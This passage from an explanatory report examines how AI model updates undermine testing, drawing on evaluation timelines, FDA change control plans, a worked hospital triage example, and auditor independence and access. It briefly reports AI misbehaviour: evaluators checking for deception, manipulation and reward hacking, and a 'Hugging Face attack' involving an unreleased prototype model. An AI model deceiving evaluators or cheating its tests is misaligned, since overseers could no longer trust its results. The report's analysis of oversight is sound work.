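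Model changes matter more for a trial whose outcome takes longer to appear. The Kenyan researchers needed to follow each patient for only 14 days, so a hospital could run a similar trial while the version it tested was still current. The MASAI researchers had to wait up to two years after each scan, and more funding would not have shortened that wait. If a company replaced its screening model every year, nobody could finish such a trial before the version it tested was replaced.

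### Days to test a frontier model

Outside evaluators usually get a new model shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators still get days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. The examples in the table come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with Claude's help and spot-checked it.

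| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Developers often don't disclose these times, so the examples may not be typical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks. None of the five evaluations lasted that long, and AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If American officials got the full 30 days available under Trump's voluntary review, they would have about as long as the EU code suggests.

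AISI can run its automated tests in three working days, but not the slower tests it uses when a result looks worrying. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with longer access can design tests for the particular model, and correct and repeat tests that go wrong.

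But if testing starts earlier, the model may not be finished. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a copy saved during development), and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen warns that the versions evaluators receive may differ meaningfully from those the public gets. A law that required a month of testing would therefore also need to limit how much the developer could change the model during that month.

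A model can also become more capable after release without any change to its weights, as when inexpensive software overturned Booz Allen's ranking of models' hacking ability. Some developers try to allow for such gains in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a policy in which the developer leaves a margin when comparing a model with a capability threshold, in case someone steals or fine-tunes the model in the following months. The developer admits in the policy that estimating these effects is "very difficult".

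### Which results carry over

Findings about the setting where a model is used carry over best from one version to the next. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that was as accurate as specialists on old images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images or time out. A hospital that knew this would have reason to check its lighting and internet before trying any later version.

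Results from a comparison group can be reused too. Active Site could compare a newer model with the 76 people who had only the internet in 2025, and so recruit half as many participants. But the new recruits might be more or less able than the old ones, so the researchers would be less confident that the model caused any difference.

Error rates and refusal rates don't carry over from one model to the next. Refusal rates, for example, rose sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Findings about users partly carry over. Patients will probably still leave out symptoms, but a newer model may be better at asking about them.

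In tests for dangerous capabilities, an alarming result stays useful longer than a reassuring one. Once a model has broken into a hardened network, evaluators should assume that its successor can too, unless they have evidence that the developer has removed the ability. A failed attempt is evidence only about the model tested, with the tools it had at the time. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy did not indicate what GPT-6 Astra could do there.

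A hospital has reason to retest after any change to the model, since even an improved version may make new mistakes. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can focus on changes that might make the model, or the tools around it, more powerful.

### Changes approved in advance

When a medical device maker applies to the FDA to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

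*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), explains what a plan contains. The maker lists specific changes and says how it will develop, test and install each one, including when it would go back to the old version. It also assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. For example, a company could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but it would need a new application to make the monitor predict something else. It could extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but it could not start offering the tool to patients.

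*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people without it, and it had to be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. The maker tested it on patients whose data it had not used for training.

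Fibresolve's fixed overall targets prevent small losses from adding up across updates. If each version could be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could lower performance by 10 points even though every one of them passed. But subgroup results are compared with the previous version, so accuracy for a small group of patients could still decline a little with each update.

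Change control plans are still uncommon. The FDA authorised the first in 2020, according to Covington, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The plans also depend on the maker knowing what will change and controlling when. A maker that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model may not be able to do either.

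In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to handle model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists options ranging from recording a change in the maker's own quality system to getting the FDA's permission first. The FDA also asks how contracts and technical controls could help makers notice when a supplier has changed its model. Lenz points out that existing rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift even when its design stays the same.

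One of the FDA's ideas is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including periodically repeating the original benchmarks. Lenz says that the FDA has long formally allowed such a trade but has been reluctant to make it. The trade would also depend on monitoring that can detect omissions, which ordinary incident reports often miss.

### Trials that continue across versions

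Another remedy is to make updating part of what a trial tests. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, call this dynamic deployment. Developers usually train a model, freeze it and then deploy it, but in dynamic deployment, training, use and monitoring happen at the same time. The trial covers the whole system, including the staff, the interface and the procedure for making changes. A hospital could switch to a newer language model, or to another company's, without ending the trial.

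The hospital would collect measures such as how many patients return within 30 days or how long doctors spend on each note, and use them to improve the system. Rosenthal and colleagues cite early drug trials as a precedent. For more than 30 years, researchers in such trials have used results from earlier patients to decide which treatment later ones get. A hospital can also keep a control group that doesn't use the system, to measure the system's effect as it changes.

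That would help a hospital that expects to keep updating its system learn whether patients do better with the system and its updates than without them. The hospital wouldn't learn whether any particular version was good, because a harmful version used for six weeks might hardly affect the average for the year.

The method also assumes that feedback arrives before the next change. A hospital can measure the time doctors spend on notes within days, but must wait at least a month to find out which patients returned within 30 days. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* raises the related ethical problem that an unvalidated update partway through a trial could endanger patients. Hospitals would therefore still need to test each new version before using it on patients.

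Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would have to pay for the systems that collect and use this feedback. Many of the leading models are also proprietary, so a hospital couldn't retrain them itself. Rosenthal and colleagues also think continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots and for systems that act without human supervision.

### Retesting on a schedule or after a gain

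The Massachusetts proposal, reported by The Information, would have independent evaluators assess the most capable models every four months. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a model has changed enough to need a test. Regular tests can also catch dangers that come from new tools or new ways around the safeguards. METR has shown that outsiders can assess companies in this way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models during one fixed month, whether or not those models were about to be released.

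Anyone who retests at fixed intervals assumes that danger grows little between tests. If tests were four months apart, at least one would have fallen within the six months it took OpenAI's models to go from High to possibly Critical in cybersecurity. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than four months apart, so the public could have been using both before the next scheduled test.

The alternative is to retest when a model becomes more capable. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access for evaluators may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for deeper access and more information about the model. The developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* combines capability with time by treating a model as notably capable once six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation have accumulated.

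*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more detailed proposal. A developer would have to file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety tests and further training for a fixed period, at first 10 days and perhaps eventually 90. The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait.

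This would solve some of the problems with testing before release. The hash would let an auditor confirm that the developer was using the weights the evaluators had tested, though it wouldn't reveal a change in the tools or instructions around them. Because the comparison is with the last model to complete the wait, a developer couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. The wait would also come before the developer's own staff used the model widely, and that use may already carry some of the danger.

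All such triggers require someone to measure the gain before the full test begins, which is difficult when a model has already reached the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a trigger based on that benchmark could not detect a more capable successor. Capability gains are also the wrong trigger for a hospital, because a new version could be better at mathematics and hacking but worse at recognising a stroke.

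### Keeping the old version

For critical uses, a buyer could insist on a frozen version, which the supplier promises not to change, so that a trial's results continue to apply. Charnock and colleagues want outside researchers to have lasting access to older versions, because researchers can't repeat a test on a model that is no longer available.

But even when a hospital freezes a model, the patients and the way staff use the product still change. The hospital also gives up improvements, as the organisations that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis software did.

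A hospital can keep a frozen version of a model only as long as the supplier provides it, unless the hospital has its own copy of the weights. Nobody can recall open weights, which worries people who fear catastrophe but would also let a hospital keep the version it had validated. Freezing a model does much less to limit its dangerous capabilities, since attackers can combine an old model with new tools.

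### A hospital whose supplier changes the model

Suppose a hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day begins a year-long trial of an AI triage system in January. The hospital randomly chooses which shifts use the system. At the end of June, the system's maker announces that the underlying model will become unavailable in 60 days and that a newer one will replace it. These numbers are invented.

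The hospital should first ask the maker what will change and whether an authorised change control plan covers the replacement. If the product's intended use is limited to adults, a plan can't cover using the new model to triage children.

It can then test the new version on stored records. It has seen about 36,000 patients since January, and 2,000 of them turned out to be critically ill. It runs the records of those 2,000 through both versions and counts how many patients each places too low in the queue.

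| | New version correct | New version too low |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 1,850 | 50 |
| Old version too low | 60 | 40 |

The old version placed 100 patients too low and the new version placed 90 too low, so the rate of these errors fell by half a percentage point. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.5. If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 1 point, the new version would pass.

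But the new version also misplaced 50 patients whom the old one had placed correctly. Nurses have had six months to learn when to distrust the old version, and that experience may mislead them. Someone should read those 50 records before the switch. If many are of elderly people who have fallen, for example, the hospital can warn its staff. Stored records would be less useful if the system questioned patients itself, because the new version might ask different questions.

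Next, the hospital could run the new version silently for two weeks. That would cover 2,800 patients, of whom about 155 would be critically ill. If the new version placed seven of them too low, the true rate of such errors could be from about 2% to 9%, so the test would measure accuracy poorly. It would be much better at detecting technical faults. If one answer in 100 arrived in an unusable format, the hospital could expect about 28 unusable answers.

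After the switch, the trial can continue as long as the hospital records which version it used for each patient. It should compare each version with shifts from the same months that didn't have the system, because winter and summer patients differ. With half the patients for each version, the interval around each estimate will be about 1.4 times as wide as the interval for the whole year. To detect a difference between the two versions' effects, the hospital would need about four times as many patients as to detect an overall effect of the same size. So by December it may know whether having the system helped, but probably not whether the new version was better or worse than the old one.

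The hospital also needs a fallback if the new version does badly. For the first 60 days, it could return to the old version. After that, nurses would have to sort patients without the system, as they have been doing all year on control-group shifts.

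## Who should do the testing?

The hospital in that example could test the new version on its own patients' records, but it had to ask the product's maker what had changed. The maker may have licensed the model from a developer and know little more than the hospital does. Nobody in this chain has all the information a thorough test would need.

### What each organisation knows

The developer has the model's weights and training records. It can run the model without safeguards, train it further on a dangerous task and study its internal activity. If it runs the model on its own computers, it also has logs of what people ask. The logs may show that a nurse asked about a patient's chest pain, but not whether the patient was having a heart attack.

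A hospital that uses an AI system knows what happens to its patients and can watch what nurses do with the system's advice, including on night shifts. But it usually has no access to the model's weights, and few people would want a developer to give every customer a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

This suggests a division of labour. The developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and common faults, and document the results. The deployer would use those results to plan its own tests, then validate the product for the people it serves. Outside auditors would check the work of both. The EU's AI Act follows part of this plan, but for high-risk products it assigns most of the deployer's testing to the seller.

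### Where the plan fails

To do its share of the testing, the hospital needs documentation that shows which version the developer tested and with what settings, which faults turned up, and whether the hospital's test cases were in the training data. The AI Now Institute would require developers to supply this kind of documentation, but they often keep such details secret. If a developer won't share its training data with the hospital, an auditor could search the data for the hospital's cases and report only whether any were there.

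A small clinic may have good documentation but too few patients to find out within a year how dangerous its triage system is. Suppose it sees 6,000 patients a year, of whom 60 need emergency care, and the system rates six of those 60 too low. The true error rate for emergency patients could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. If 20 such clinics pooled their results and found the same rate, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%. The Kenyan trial pooled results from 16 clinics. But pooled results can hide a clinic where the system does unusually badly, so each clinic would still have to check for local problems such as missing data.

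Responsibility for testing is least clear when a company changes the model after the developer has tested it. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a model on nurses' notes and connects it to a hospital's ordering system so it can request blood tests. The developer never tested this system, and the hospital can't examine the altered model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), a study of how people evaluate general-purpose models, warns that fine-tuning and other small changes can alter behaviour unpredictably and override built-in safety features. It would be sensible for whoever makes the last substantial change to repeat the tests whose results it might affect. But the software firm would need the developer's tests to do that, and the developer may want to keep them secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

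The plan also leaves out uses that nobody has declared, such as asking a general chatbot to explain a rash. A developer can look for these in its logs, unless other people are running the model from published weights. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests a national system for reporting harm from AI, which would show auditors where to look. It also cites research finding that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems in their streets. Regulators would therefore also have to look for harm among people who don't report it.

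### How much to ask of developers

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) puts the main responsibility on developers. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, was advising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The institute argues that developers know most about a model's training, safeguards and weaknesses, and that officials can supervise a handful of major developers more easily than a much larger number of deployers, many of which have little money.

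Deployers would still be liable if they misused a system on purpose or modified it harmfully. The institute favours joint and several liability, under which an injured person can generally claim full damages from any one of the responsible organisations, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. That would give the developer, the software firm and the hospital a reason to test the altered triage system, but none of them would gain the information they lack.

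The institute's argument is convincing for catastrophic misuse. A clinic can't find out whether the model behind its triage system would help someone make a weapon, and having every clinic try would be wasteful and dangerous. The argument is weaker for everyday reliability, because the developer doesn't know what happened to the patients. Part of the developer's advantage comes from information it withholds, which a law could require it to share.

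The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and campaign groups in early 2024. It concluded that evaluations alone can't establish the safety of a model or of the products built on it, because laboratory results may not hold in use and companies can choose which tests to run. Interviewees also said that the results didn't always change a company's decision to release a model. Sometimes they do, as when OpenAI voluntarily delayed GPT-6 Astra. The Institute wants regulators to have the power to block a release.

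It still wants developers and governments to invest in evaluations. It thought evaluations were already useful for exploring risks, fairly useful for investigating a particular model, and least ready to serve as a compulsory test before sale. The two institutes therefore disagree more about how much a good result should prove than about whether developers should test. Both also want outsiders to examine the models.

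### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor described as independent may still have been hired by the organisation it audits. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other fields. In ten of them, the auditor is a third party, meaning neither the audited organisation nor one of its customers. The audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor in six of those ten, and a regulator does so in the other four.

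| What the auditor examines | Who chooses and pays | When audits happen | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | The company | For every company covered, repeatedly | Laboratory tests |
| Company accounts | The company, which must rotate auditors | For every company covered, repeatedly | Site visits, financial statements and records of how the company is run |
| Greenhouse gas emissions in California | The company, which must rotate auditors | For every company covered, repeatedly | Site visits, emissions data and interviews |
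| Clinical trials | The regulator | After a complaint | Site visits and patient records |
| Nursing homes | The regulator | For every home, repeatedly | Site visits, clinical records, surveys and interviews |

Raji and colleagues warn that an audit may be little better than a company's own review if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and doesn't have to act on the result.

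The best evidence on how payment affects auditors is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits. Auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund than when they were paid by the firms they inspected. Non-randomised studies are consistent with this. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones, and are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails them. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.

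Selling other services to the organization it audits can also compromise an auditor. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. A consultancy that audits a hospital's triage system while hoping to install the next one would have the same conflict of interest.

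Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective, since it comes from so many fields. But car inspectors and accountants have little in common except that the people they judge can hire someone else, as AI companies also can. Rotating auditors is a less certain remedy. A new auditor can take a fresh look, but it may need a long time to understand a large company's data, and its replacement will have to learn the data again.

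Raji and colleagues would rather have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and says that safety claims still depend entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. This overlooks government teams such as AISI, although AISI can test a model before release only if the developer shares it.

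A government can also be a poor judge of who should test. The Trump administration, for example, temporarily asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Official tests can also miss important faults. Before 2019, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. When NIST did measure them, it found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outside researchers had already exposed the problem, which is one reason Raji and colleagues want journalists, law firms and public interest groups to have access, as well as official auditors.

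### What the auditor can see

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. An auditor hired by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models.

After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November 2026 the company announced a trial programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.

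NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors will see some internal models and training processes. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

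These restrictions could hide what an auditor needs to find. Raji and colleagues cite a study of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews. An auditor who could talk only to approved staff might never have heard about the unauthorised message board that one OpenAI team noticed before the Hugging Face attack.

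The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks for much more. It says evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who worries about catastrophe, Arvind Narayanan, who argued that safety is not a property of models, and Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition. People who disagree about which test matters most can evidently agree on the access outside evaluators should have.

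Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose before the model was finished. Apollo is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so it has an interest in making this argument. However, the model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype, which supports Apollo's claim.

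The timing of a visit can also affect what an auditor finds. Patients at 205 English hospitals thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. A hospital could similarly put its best nurses on duty for an audit of its triage system. Unannounced visits would reduce this problem, and an auditor with access to stored records could choose to examine a date months earlier.

Some checks need less access. For its facial recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a special interface instead of handing them over. An auditor could measure a triage system's error rate this way, but couldn't learn whether the developer had ignored its own staff's warnings.

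### What the public can see

A buyer needs to know what an auditor tested and what it left out. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read its audit. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its product as 100% accurate across demographic groups when tested with a method the ACLU had used, but the test did not address lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its pictures of faces.

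Raji and colleagues propose a register of all AI audits, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply to see it. Auditors shouldn't publish everything, because a report on a dangerous model might include prompts that get past its safeguards, and a report on a hospital might identify patients. The body that oversees American financial auditors keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. A 12-month wait would often be too long for AI, since a faulty model might be retired before its users learn about the fault.

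The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would let companies remove material only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's assessors can publish their findings after the company removes confidential information. How much the public learns will depend largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

### Conflicts of interest in a new profession

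*‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, a CalMatters story published by the Lost Coast Outpost in October 2026, described evaluators as a new class of professionals that lawmakers increasingly turn to. California had adopted two laws about them the month before. One sets standards for the organisations that employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of them.

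Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the laws, told CalMatters that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. She said evaluators were telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and doesn't show that any evaluator changed a report, but it describes the same pressure that affects car inspectors.

Refusing a company's money removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models, and it uses a significant amount of free access.

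Personal ties are also common. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

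Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies review each other's models. Competitors would have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and could learn trade secrets.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, has written its own independence standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. According to the paper, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The paper also says the standard can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.

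His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces funding for many of the Forum's members to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given a lot of money to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. Such ties could bias a report in either direction. An evaluator hoping for a job at a developer has a reason to find little wrong, while one that depends on donors who fear catastrophe may have a reason to find danger. But ties alone don't show that a particular finding is wrong. METR, for instance, openly reported the limits of its investigation at OpenAI.

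California's register addresses one of the gaps Bak-Coleman describes. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, auditors could not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it. They also could not audit a company if a relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Evaluators' fear of losing access is harder to forbid, because it can arise without a job offer or even a conversation. A law could reduce that fear by giving accredited evaluators a right to return, regardless of what they have published.

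### How many evaluators there are

*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills for audits as demanding as those proposed in Massachusetts. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies run themselves. The Forum's letter had more than 200 signatories by October, but many were academics or campaigners, so that number is a poor guide to how many people could carry out an audit.

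A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests how many evaluators a law might require. Suppose five developers each have one model that evaluators must test three times a year, and each test takes six people six weeks. That is 540 person-weeks of work a year, or about 12 people working full-time. If cybersecurity, biology and loss of control each needed a separate team of that size, the total would be about 36. That is a small number for a profession, but developers also want to hire people with the rare skills these evaluators would need.

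Auditing deployers would take more people, even if each audit were brief. Sending two auditors to each of a thousand hospitals for two weeks a year would take about 90 full-time auditors. Most would need to understand both statistics and emergency medicine, but not how to break into a network or grow a virus.

Training would matter as much as recruitment. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. New AI auditors would probably disagree at least as often, since they have no agreed code to apply yet.

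Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, two members of Congress, are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private organisations hire staff. Government auditing could help with the most capable models, because only a few developers make them. A clinic is more likely to get help by sharing an auditor with nearby clinics, as it might already share a laboratory.
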